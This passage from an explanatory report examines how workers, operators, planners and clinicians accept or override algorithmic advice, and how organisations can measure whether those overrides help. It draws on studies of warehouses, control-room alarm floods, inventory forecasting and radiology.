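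These figures come from a vendor and describe the forecasts, not how maintainers responded to them. The 92% also appears to cover only scored alerts. If maintainers mostly score alerts on parts they have removed and examined, the figure leaves out the alerts they dismissed, which may have been weaker. A buyer should ask how many alerts the system issued, how many led to an inspection or a replacement, and what technicians found when they opened the part.

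A planner may have good reason not to act on a forecast. Suppose that replacing a pump now costs $4,000 and that leaving it in place costs $40,000 if it fails. Replacement saves money only if the chance of failure is above 4,000 ÷ 40,000, or 10%. If such forecasts come true one time in twenty, a planner who ignores them saves an average of $2,000 each time. If the pump's failure could bring down an aircraft, the potential harm is far greater and the planner should act on a much smaller chance. The override rate for a whole fleet combines both kinds of part, so it would be more useful to report separate rates for parts whose failure is dangerous and parts whose failure is only inconvenient.

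Once a technician has replaced a pump, nobody can observe whether the old one would have failed, but a workshop can take it apart and look for wear. This test is imperfect, since a worn part might have lasted another year, but it's far better than counting every replacement as a success.

The log also needs to include the deadline for each recommendation. If the software recommends replacing a part within 50 flying hours and the planner waits for the scheduled inspection at 80, the planner has accepted the diagnosis but rejected the timing. A depot that records only "replaced" or "not replaced" will count this as following the recommendation, even though the aircraft flew 30 hours past the recommended limit. The same applies to trains, buses and lorries, which also come into the depot on a schedule.

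### Computed routes

Adherence is harder to score for a delivery route than for a decision about a single box or pump, because a route consists of many decisions that depend on one another. Suppose the software plans 120 stops and the driver changes only one, moving it from tenth place to hundredth because the customer isn't open yet. The stops in between each move one place earlier, so 91 of the 120 stops are out of position and adherence by position is only 24%. If the depot instead counts how many of the plan's pairs of consecutive stops the driver kept, adherence is 116 out of 119, or 97%.

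The second measure is closer to what happened, because the driver made only one decision. A depot that uses the first could conclude that its drivers disregard the software. Comparing planned and actual distance is another option, but it can penalise a driver who takes a longer route to avoid a closed road or to deliver within a customer's opening hours.

Alibaba's 5.8% figure for packers is not a good benchmark for drivers, because the two jobs differ. Packers follow or change an instruction within minutes, with a supervisor nearby and all the items in front of them. Drivers work alone for hours and learn things about streets, loading bays and customers that the software may not have. A depot could run the software for a few weeks without showing drivers its routes, to measure how closely those routes already match the drivers' usual rounds.

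### Why these rates are lower than for hospital alerts

The gap between warehouse and hospital override rates narrows when both are counted the same way. Alibaba's software gives an instruction for every package, including thousands of instructions nobody would dispute, whereas a prescribing alert appears only when the software flags an order a physician has already placed. In one study by van der Sijs, alerts interrupted 14% of orders and physicians overrode 94% of the alerts. If each interrupted order set off one alert, physicians overrode the software in about 13% of all orders. On the same assumption, the figure was about 32% in another of her studies, where alerts interrupted 36% of orders.

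Packers switched boxes for about 30% of the packages where Alibaba's researchers expected trouble. Counting only these contentious decisions raises the warehouse override rate from 5.8% to about 30%, while counting every decision lowers the hospital rate from above 90% to between 13% and 32%. The hospital rate is still higher on either basis, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the headline rates.

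Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference between packers and physicians. The packer gets the instruction before choosing a box, so following it is easiest, whereas the physician has to undo a decision. Physical work also gives quick feedback. A packer finds out within a minute whether the items fit, and soon learns which orders the software gets right, but a physician who overrides an interaction alert may never hear what happened to the patient. These experiments have not isolated either explanation, but both would also fit the pattern at Sanford Health, where physicians accepted nearly all genetic alerts about a drug the patient had not taken before.

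Monitoring and lack of discretion are less reassuring reasons for a low override rate. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of warehouses in India, reports on handheld devices that guide workers to the right shelf and record how long each task takes. One interviewee described a system that reportedly kept enforcing performance targets while the warehouse was flooded. Workers in that position may follow an instruction to avoid a penalty, and the log will look the same as if they had agreed.

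Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, found something similar over two years of research on Amazon's warehouse workers, which included 16 interviews. Amazon sets the pace of work and tracks it through scanners and barcodes, and managers can use the resulting scores to discipline or dismiss people. Workers seldom confronted the system openly but developed what they called "tricks" to cope with it, and the records did not always match the work they had done. The low rate of open refusal in such a warehouse is weak evidence of the quality of the instructions.

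People also comply for reasons other than fear. In a field experiment in a Chinese warehouse, described in UCLA Anderson Review, workers considered task assignments fairer and worked more productively when they believed the assignments came from an algorithm rather than a human manager. Workers who suspect their supervisor of having favourites may welcome an instruction that treats everyone alike.

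The Amazon managers who resisted the staffing software worked in the same kind of building as the people with scanners, but they had the authority to refuse and were responsible for the results. Someone estimating the override rate for a new industrial tool will therefore learn more from how much authority its users have than from their industry. Checking a sample of the physical work against the log also helps, for example by opening some sealed boxes or counting the people at a station, because workers with little freedom to refuse an instruction have the most reason to hide that they didn't follow it.

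## What to expect in control rooms

Alibaba's packers decide something every few minutes, whereas an operator in a chemical plant's control room may watch the screens for hours without having to intervene, then face several urgent decisions at once. Automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets, and an alarm sounds when a measurement passes a set limit. The operator then has to find the cause, choose a response and carry it out before the problem spreads. The pace can change in the same way in a power-grid control room or an air traffic centre, for example when a storm brings down a power line or closes a flight route.

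Advice would help most at such moments, but that is also when operators have the least time to check it. Checking is even harder after a long quiet spell. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) points out that operators who have spent a long time monitoring automated equipment may have lost track of the plant's condition when an alarm suddenly requires them to act.

### Alarm rates and the time they leave

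Because the parts of a plant affect one another, one fault can trigger many alarms. Ung (2025), in *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, gives the example of a blocked valve, which can set off a high-pressure alarm on one side and low-pressure and low-flow alarms on the other. None of these alarms identifies the blocked valve as the cause. Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, defines a flood as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when fewer than five do.

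The best-known limits come from EEMUA 191, a guide published in 1999 by an association of companies that use industrial equipment. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, set out its categories and labelled two ranges that the guide had left blank (2 to 5 in normal running, and 10 to 20 after an upset):

| Alarms per operator in ten minutes | Average in normal running | First ten minutes after a major upset |
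|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Definitely excessive |

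EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems*, is now in its fourth edition (2024). According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the American standard ISA-18.2 uses similar values of one or two alarms per ten minutes in steady running and fewer than ten in any ten minutes. The magazine Chemical Engineering notes that such targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents.

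An analysis of video recordings from training simulators, cited by Reising and Montgomery, gives some experimental support for the upper limit. Operators needed an average of 49 seconds per alarm. If they should be busy for no more than 80% of the time, they can handle about one alarm a minute (49 ÷ 0.8 = 61 seconds). Ten alarms in ten minutes would then leave them no time to read advice.

An operator can deal with about ten alarms in ten minutes, and many plants exceed that limit during upsets. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, most of them in North America. The average was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, and about a third of the consoles averaged less than one. But 24 of the 37 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The companies tended to supply data from their better consoles, so the typical plant was probably worse.

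These data are more than twenty years old, and some sites have since cut their alarm rates sharply. Emerson, which sells alarm-management software, reported in 2026 that a Romanian refinery had gone from more than two million alarms a month to fewer than 50,000. The rate for the whole refinery fell from about 460 alarms every ten minutes to about 12. If six operators shared these equally, each would get two every ten minutes, which is at the limit of what is manageable under the guidance.

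In 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed one of the best-documented alarm floods. For several hours, operators had failed to notice liquid building up in the vessel that eventually overflowed. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. At one minute per alarm, they could have handled 22 between them. In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, concluded that the excessive number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective.

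An AI system that correctly named the overfilling vessel could have been very valuable there, but only if the operators had noticed its message on a crowded screen and believed it. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. The same test is useful for recommendations, which should also leave time for checking. If the pressure will reach its limit in four minutes, the adjustment takes one minute and the pressure takes two more to respond, the operator has one minute to decide whether the advice is right.

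### The Turin experiments

Researchers at Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and partner organisations tested AI advice in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23, each with more support than the one before:

| Group | Alarms ranked by urgency | Procedures | AI advice |
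|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

Each participant faced three faults, in order of difficulty. First, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. Second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup and turn down a pump while the backup started. Third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood. Only a worker out in the plant could repair the fault, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

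*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two models that produced the AI advice. A probabilistic model, built from the plant's physical equations and expert knowledge, identified the fault, sometimes before any alarm sounded, and displayed the steps to take. A second model, which had learned by trial and error, calculated the exact setting. By design, if that setting falls outside the range that the probabilistic model supports, the operator sees only the range. Participants clicked a button to acknowledge the advice and then made the change themselves.

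Abbas and colleagues compared people who had the AI advice with people who did not; both groups had procedures on screen. They report 47 participants but give group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48. Those with the advice reacted and recovered sooner, chose settings closer to the written procedure, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. Managers who measured only response times would have concluded that the advice made the plant safer.

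The group with advice also scored lower on situational awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next), although the paper's abstract describes an increase. Lower awareness matters little while the advice is right, but if the advice stops or is wrong, the operator has to take over with a poorer understanding of what the plant is doing.

*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) analysed body measurements from 41 participants in the same simulated plant. During critical alarms, pupils were about 8% smaller in the group with advice. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Pupils widen with mental effort, so the researchers concluded that the advice had reduced participants' mental load. But smaller pupils could also mean that the group with advice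 were thinking less about the plant, which would fit their lower awareness.

The advice was hardest to follow during the alarm flood, when the group with AI became less accurate and reported a higher workload. The recommended cooling setting went up and down continually, so participants following it exactly had to keep adjusting a control by hand while also attending to the alarms.

Simply ranking the alarms may also have helped in the flood. Amazu and colleagues found that significantly fewer people in the second group than in the first let the reactor reach its critical temperature. This was one of 31 comparisons between those two groups, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, a plant that starts ranking its alarms and introduces an AI adviser in the same month won't know which change caused any improvement.

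### How participants used the advice

None of the Turin analyses described here reports what percentage of recommendations people followed. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what they did. Many participants in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had too little time to work through a procedure, and several did not notice the AI's suggestions at first. Others tried to follow the procedures and the AI at once, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI.

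Someone who turns to the AI only when time is short has the least time to check its advice. If operators at a real plant behave the same way, a monthly average will combine many calm situations where they hardly used the advice with a few urgent ones where they relied on it completely.

Clicks on the acknowledgement button were a poor record of how participants used the advice. Participants frequently forgot to click it, and some who used the advice skipped essential steps. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue, but a log would show this as a deliberate decision to stop the plant.

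Abbas and colleagues used a better measure, the gap over time between the setting the AI recommended and the one the participant chose. Larger gaps were associated with slower recovery. But they treated the AI's setting as ideal, which is reasonable only in a simulation where the researchers chose the fault. In a working plant, an operator could create the same gap because they know a sensor is faulty. The gap also doesn't show why a person departed from the recommendation. If the recommended temperature swings between 60 and 80 degrees and the operator holds it at 70, the average gap may be close to 10 degrees whether the operator thought a steady setting was safer or couldn't keep up with the changes.

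The researchers also examined six people in the AI group more closely. Those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures, while the least experienced favoured the AI. One participant followed the procedures, failed to control the fault, and afterwards gave the AI a higher trust score than the participant who had relied on it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that this person believed the AI's advice would have worked. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but the case is a good reason to record what people do rather than rely on a trust questionnaire alone.

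Participants were not much more likely to follow human advice than AI advice during the alarm flood. In the third scenario, a supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none did, according to Amazu and colleagues. People therefore seem to be hard to advise in an alarm flood partly because of the flood itself, not because they distrust AI.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

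The AI in Turin was built to give good advice on the faults in the test. Ung, at Polytechnique Montréal, examined what happens when the advice is wrong. In an experiment with 20 chemical engineering students, a display showed the likely cause of an alarm flood, with a confidence percentage, and updated the diagnosis after three, six, nine and twelve alarms. A researcher controlled the diagnoses, but the students thought an AI was producing them. Each student faced two different faults and received a correct diagnosis for one and an incorrect diagnosis for the other. Ung had warned the students that the AI could be wrong, and the alarms and measurements contained enough information to find the real cause.

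| | Correct diagnosis | Incorrect diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time, change in the feed mixture | 64 seconds | 141 seconds |
| Average response time, loss of one ingredient | 68 seconds | 174 seconds |

The students' odds of taking the right corrective action were about seven times as high when the diagnosis was correct, although 20 students are too few for a precise figure. When the diagnosis was incorrect, they tended to act on it. They also took more than twice as long, so many had probably noticed that something didn't fit, but they often still didn't find the real cause.

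Students reported less trust in the AI after the runs with a wrong diagnosis. They filled in the questionnaire at the end of each run, so the drop in trust may have come too late to affect their decision. The experiment also had no runs without a diagnosis, so it can't show how much wrong advice harmed students' performance, or how much right advice improved it, compared with working alone.

An earlier experiment by Ung, also with 20 participants, did include runs without the tool. Correct diagnoses reduced workload and improved awareness when the alarms did not point clearly to the cause, but brought no significant benefit when the cause was clear from the alarms. The advice therefore helped most when operators would find it hardest to check, which supports Bainbridge's objection to asking people to supervise a system that outperforms them.

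Students may respond differently from experienced operators. Ung cites a study of eleven qualified operators on a simulated ethylene plant, in which better alarm management together with AI-based automation reduced workload and lost material. In another study Ung cites, software warned operators of critical alarms up to 90 seconds ahead. The operators could respond earlier but were not significantly better at finding the root cause.

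Simulations also leave out most of the time operators spend waiting for something to go wrong. In the first two Turin scenarios, the fault began 60 seconds in. Participants had good reason to stay alert, as in the Siemens experiment, so the results probably understate how often an operator in the sixth hour of an uneventful night shift would miss a suggestion or accept a wrong one.

### Open-loop and closed-loop operation

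Process plants also use software in quieter periods to find more profitable settings, such as the reactor temperature that yields the most product for the fuel used. In advisory mode, which engineers call open-loop operation, the software displays a suggested setpoint and the operator enters it. In autonomous mode, which they call closed-loop operation, the software sends the setpoint directly to the plant's controllers.

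Moving from open-loop advice to closed-loop control removes a delay as well as the operator's check. Suppose the software calculates at 10:00 that a reactor should run at 342 degrees. The operator enters the value at 10:20, but by then the raw material has changed and the best temperature is 338. The log records the advice as followed, and the disappointing yield counts against the software. An open-loop trial can therefore underrate software that has to make frequent adjustments, as in the Turin alarm flood.

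Abbas and colleagues saw two solutions to that problem: let the software act alone when the situation becomes too complex to follow its advice by hand, or leave the fault to the operator. They also trained a model to predict from the plant's logs when a participant would fail, and reported 95.8% accuracy in the alarm flood. Software could use such a prediction to prompt the operator for permission to take over. But they tested the control software on the same kinds of fault they had trained it for, and a real flood may start with a fault that the training didn't include.

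Operators can usually override closed-loop software by switching it off and running the process by hand. The log then has a gap instead of rejected recommendations. Plants should therefore track utilisation, the share of available hours in which the software is on. It measures acceptance of closed-loop control much as an override rate measures acceptance of advice. But supervision alone can keep utilisation high, as it would have at the plant Bainbridge knew of, where managers stayed on the night shift to stop operators from switching to manual.

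A monthly average can hide how often operators switch the software off during upsets. Suppose a plant runs for 720 hours in a month, 40 of them during upsets, and operators switch the software off for 36 hours. Utilisation is 95%, which looks like near-complete acceptance. But if 30 of those 36 hours fell during upsets, the software was off for three-quarters of the upset hours and less than 1% of the rest. The plant would have only 10 hours of evidence from that month on how the software handles upsets.

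Utilisation can also be high when the software has little influence. An operator who distrusts the software may leave it on but narrow its limits, for example by allowing the temperature to move only between 340 and 341 degrees. The record should therefore include those limits and how often the software reaches them. It should also include why operators switched the software off, since the reason may be a broken sensor or planned maintenance rather than distrust.

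### Aircraft and power lines

Air traffic controllers often have several safe solutions to choose from. If two aircraft are on course to pass too close together, the controller can turn either one or change its altitude. A controller who rejects a recommended left turn may prefer a descent, so the rejection doesn't mean either the controller or the software was wrong.

As at Alibaba, developers can get more advice accepted by making it closer to what people would have done anyway, but the advice may then change fewer decisions. Suppose a tool gives advice on 100 conflicts, and controllers who can't see the advice would choose the same solution in 40. With the advice on screen, they choose it in 70, so the tool has changed 30 decisions. The developers then train it to imitate each controller's habits. Controllers would now choose the same solution in 65 conflicts without seeing the advice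 and in 80 with it, so the tool changes only 15 decisions. That may be an improvement if the controllers' habits are sound and the tool mainly saves them time. If the tool was meant to correct poor choices, it has become less effective despite its higher acceptance rate.

Cockpit collision-avoidance commands are a useful comparison because pilots must normally obey them. When another aircraft comes dangerously close, the equipment issues a command to climb or descend. A pilot may move in the right direction but too late or too gently, so an airline has to compare the command with the recorded flight path to judge whether it was followed. Because pilots aren't supposed to weigh up the command, a poor response suggests surprise, gaps in training or a conflicting instruction more than a considered rejection. A refusal can't be interpreted in the same way when an advisory system leaves the choice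 to its users.

In a power-grid control room, some of the most important advice concerns events that may never happen. Software might recommend reducing the flow on one line because it would overload if a neighbouring line failed. If the chance of that failure is one in a thousand each time, an operator who ignored 100 such recommendations would have about a 90% chance of seeing no harm, even if every recommendation was correct. The operator could reasonably conclude from experience that the advice is overcautious. Engineers can test the advice by simulating the failure from the recorded state of the grid and checking whether the line would have overloaded with and without the recommended change.

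## Judging whether overrides were right

An American car parts chain had software that flagged slow-selling products for removal from its shops. Its buyers rejected more than half of the suggestions. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the company wanted to know whether the buyers were acting out of pride or using information the software lacked.

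The buyers did have information that the software lacked. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealer, so an independent shop has almost no sales history for parts that fit new models. The dealers order from manufacturers such as Bosch, and a buyer who talks to someone at the manufacturer can find out early which parts are selling. If most overrides are based on this kind of knowledge, a company that forbids them loses information it can't get any other way.

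The opposing view is that people override good advice even when they know nothing extra. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe review meetings at British companies where managers found a reason for every swing in a sales graph, including the random ones. Many of their changes to the software's forecasts were tiny, as if to show that they were still doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people at these meetings change more of the early forecasts than the later ones. At the fashion chain Zara, according to the business school IESE, most managers departed from pricing advice more often when they had too many recommendations to check. Fatigue and overload don't give anyone better information, so overrides that result from them make the software's advice worse.

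Both accounts can be true of the same buyer on the same day, so a site has to find out which of its overrides help. It can't do that from its log alone.

### The missing outcome

The company never sees what would have happened if a buyer had followed the advice, just as no one sees the result of a furnace setpoint that an operator rejects. Economists call a related difficulty the selective labels problem, in which whether anyone learns the right answer depends on the decision under review. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of chest disease. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, whether the patient gets it depends on the radiologist's recommendation. So a radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI warning may prevent the test that would have exposed the mistake.

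*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors may never learn whether a machine is better than they are, because they don't explore enough and see a biased selection of results. Long experience of overriding a system is therefore weak evidence that the overrides are right.

### Blinded expert review

A site can ask experts what should have been done. They should be given the facts available at the time but not the outcome, and shouldn't know which option came from the software and which from the person. Each expert should judge the case alone before any discussion.

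Agarwal and colleagues built their standard of correctness in much this way. Five experienced chest radiologists each estimated the probability of disease in 324 past patients, and the researchers counted a condition as present if the average exceeded 50%. Averaging the probabilities takes into account how sure each expert was. If two experts say 95% and 90% and three say 45%, the average is 64%, so the condition counts as present, although a majority vote would have counted it as absent. The experts assessed every patient, whatever the original doctor did, which removes the selective labels problem.

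The verdict is still an opinion, and experts reading a file may lack the facts that justified the override. That was one reason to doubt the Kenyan panel's finding that most responses to red alerts were unjustified. Reviewers can reduce this weakness by judging each case twice, first with only the data the system had and then with the reason the person recorded. If they favour the advice at first and the override afterwards, information the system lacked changed their verdict. If they favour the override from the start, the system mishandled data it already had, which is a fault for its developers to fix.

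### Randomly honouring overrides

The car-parts chain used a stronger method. Its buyers reviewed the software's recommendations as usual, but the company applied their overrides in some shops and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. Because the selection was random, results from the shops without the overrides show what the rejected advice would have achieved in the others.

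Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* that profitability fell by 5.77% when buyers at a car parts company could override the software's recommendations. For products new to the market, however, overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University. The overall result was negative because most car parts are for older models, where the software had plenty of data and the buyers had little to add. Banning all overrides because of the average result would also have prevented the profitable ones.

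A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that profitability was 4.92% higher when merchants could adjust the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm than when they could not. These merchants changed an input and the algorithm still calculated stock levels, whereas merchants in the first experiment vetoed the algorithm's decision. That may explain the reversal, but the experiments differed in other ways and neither compared the two kinds of override directly.

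The override rate would not have shown where merchants were useful. In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues report that merchants changed the forecast for 82% of established products with high total margins and 79% of those with low ones, but the changes raised profits in the first group and had no detectable effect in the second. Across all 17,476 products, the tenth with the highest margins accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. By the researchers' figures, restricting merchants to the top three tenths would have raised the gain by about 7%, because their changes to some of the less profitable products lost money. That estimate depends on choosing the best groups after the fact, so the improvement in another year would probably be smaller.

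The appendix also shows why private information is not enough to make an override worthwhile. Let *ε* be the error in the software's forecast and *η* the amount the merchant adds to it. The variance of the new error is:

var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*)

Adjustments add variance of their own, var(*η*). They reduce the total error variance only if they tend to offset the software's errors, with a negative covariance larger in size than half of var(*η*). In the experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130 (twice the size of the covariance, −2,065), a net reduction of about 1,768. Had the covariance been −1,000, the merchants would still have known something useful, but their changes would have added a net 361 units of variance.

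A company can test whether overrides help without randomising every decision. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* describes two experiments covering more than 700,000 products at Zalando, an online retailer whose managers can override its pricing algorithms. The first experiment focused on products where managers' interventions would do badly, according to a forecast of profit margins, and blocked interventions on those products.

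Hospitals can't test a physician's refusal to prescribe a drug by giving it to the patient anyway. They could instead randomise what follows an override, such as whether a pharmacist phones to discuss it. This answers a narrower question, whether a second review helps, but it leaves the decision with someone who can protect the patient.

### Comparing people who override rarely and often

Where randomising overrides is unacceptable, a site can sometimes compare staff who override at different rates. Suppose a depot's rota assigns 1,000 predicted pump failures to each of two planners, as if by chance. The first planner overrides 200 of the recommended replacements, and 30 breakdowns follow. The second overrides 400, and 42 breakdowns follow. The second planner's 200 extra overrides were therefore associated with 12 extra breakdowns, or 6 per 100 extra overrides.

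At the costs used earlier, $4,000 for a replacement and $40,000 for a failure, the extra overrides saved $800,000 and cost $480,000, so they were worth making on average. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of overriding the 200 or so recommendations that both planners would have rejected. The numbers are also too small for a firm conclusion. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 fewer breakdowns to 29 more, and the extra overrides stop saving money at 20 more.

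The method depends on the cases being alike and on the planners differing only in how readily they override. If the second planner also arranges better inspections, the benefit of those inspections may be wrongly credited to the overrides. The method also assumes that the second planner would reject every recommendation the first would, plus others. A site where the most senior person takes the hardest cases can't use the comparison unless it has another way to make the groups of cases alike.

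In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 lung scans at an American health system that used AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. These rates can't show which radiologists were right. The researchers plan to use the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate how the AI affects diagnosis and health.

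### Outcomes that appear either way

Overrides of sales forecasts are easier to judge because the eventual sales show the error in both the software's forecast and the person's. If the software predicts 600 units, a planner raises this to 650 and customers buy 580, the planner has increased the error from 20 units to 70. The main complication is that sales understate demand whenever stock runs out.

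Fildes and Goodwin examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Staff at the food company changed 91% of the software's forecasts. The retailer's staff changed only about 8%, but they had more than 26,000 to get through each week.

At the three companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people need a good reason before they risk a large change that their managers will notice. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction, probably because forecasters were too optimistic about promotions and price cuts. If the three companies had allowed only downward changes,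 the error would have fallen by more than 20 points. That rule would be impractical because some promotions do raise sales, but a company could require better evidence for upward changes.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), a fuller analysis of the four companies, confirms the effects of size and direction. The pattern has largely held up in later data. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products, and upward changes again did worse. Evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked was weak, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. This is the best evidence for the sceptical view of overrides, but it concerns accuracy, and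 the 2025 retail experiment found that better forecasts don't always increase profits.

Hospitals also occasionally get later evidence about whether an override was right, but only for an unrepresentative group of patients. In the pulmonary embolism study, 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected, both agreed that the clot was absent in 54% of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may still have been right in those cases, because the patient had probably been treated and the clot may have gone.

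### Overrides that serve a different aim

At the retailer in the four-company study, upward adjustments raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that the staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, which is a higher figure than the most likely sales. The company called both numbers "forecasts" and had never worked out how much spare stock it wanted, so nobody could say whether the adjustments were sensible.

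*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, published in 2010, examined how managers changed automatic orders in five stores of one supermarket chain, covering 19,417 combinations of products and stores. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The analysis suggests that they were accounting for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from keeping shelves full, both of which the system left out. The changes were therefore improvements for the store, even though they were errors by the system's measure of cost.

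The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and applied them automatically. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. The managers knew what the system had missed, but software could apply that knowledge more consistently than they did.

Some overrides serve aims that are worse for the company. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a car-parts retailer whose managers decide what to stock in company-owned and independent shops. When managers overrode the software, they reduced the recommended stock in 7% of cases for company-owned shops and 37% for independent ones. They did so more often for independent shops because the owners wanted to save cash and suspected the software was a sales ploy. These reductions often meant not stocking a part that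 would probably have sold.

Managers there overrode 48% of the recommendations in one product category. In 38% of all decisions they overrode the software when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they failed to step in when they might have improved on it. Justified overrides therefore made up roughly 10% of decisions. If none of the bad overrides were attempts to correct a wrong recommendation, managers overrode about half of the recommendations that needed changing and nearly half of those that didn't. They were better at choosing which recommendations to override when demand was volatile, but across the whole category their choices were close to random.

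### How radiologists combined AI predictions with their own

People can pay attention to good advice and still not benefit from it. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with the patient's clinical history, AI predictions, both, or neither. In two of the three versions of the experiment, the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI, which showed how each radiologist's estimate changed.

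The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that estimates the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of each radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so the two together contained more information than either alone. Seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists about 18% closer to it but did not improve their average accuracy. But the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

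The average concealed gains and losses that cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists updated their beliefs:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

Odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which measures how far a prediction should shift the odds. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, with the likelihood ratio adjusted for what they already knew. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own view, a pattern Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

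Giving good evidence too little weight makes it less useful, but can't by itself make decisions worse. The harm came from radiologists also treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the probability at 40%. The AI, which has probably detected the same shadow, says 30%. A radiologist who treats that as new evidence will raise their estimate, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. With the estimated weights, it rises from 40% to about 50%, even though the AI's figure was lower than the radiologist's. Someone who allowed for the overlap might have stayed at 40% or gone lower. On average, real radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, where the model of perfect updating predicts a fall.

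Accuracy meant agreement with the five experts, who also worked from the X-ray and history, so the AI may have been right in some cases that counted against it. The results held under several other definitions of the correct answer. They are averages, though, and 48% of radiologists did better with the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI advice too little weight, in an experiment where the AI gave a verbal recommendation without a probability.

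A site that records only whether advice was accepted or overridden can easily miss that the clinician and the AI relied on the same evidence. A radiologist who raises an estimate from 40% to 50% and orders a scan appears to have followed the AI, and two opinions based on the same shadow look like independent confirmation. Training staff to trust the AI more would correct their tendency to give its advice too little weight, but could make them more likely to count the same evidence twice.

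### People alone, AI alone and both together

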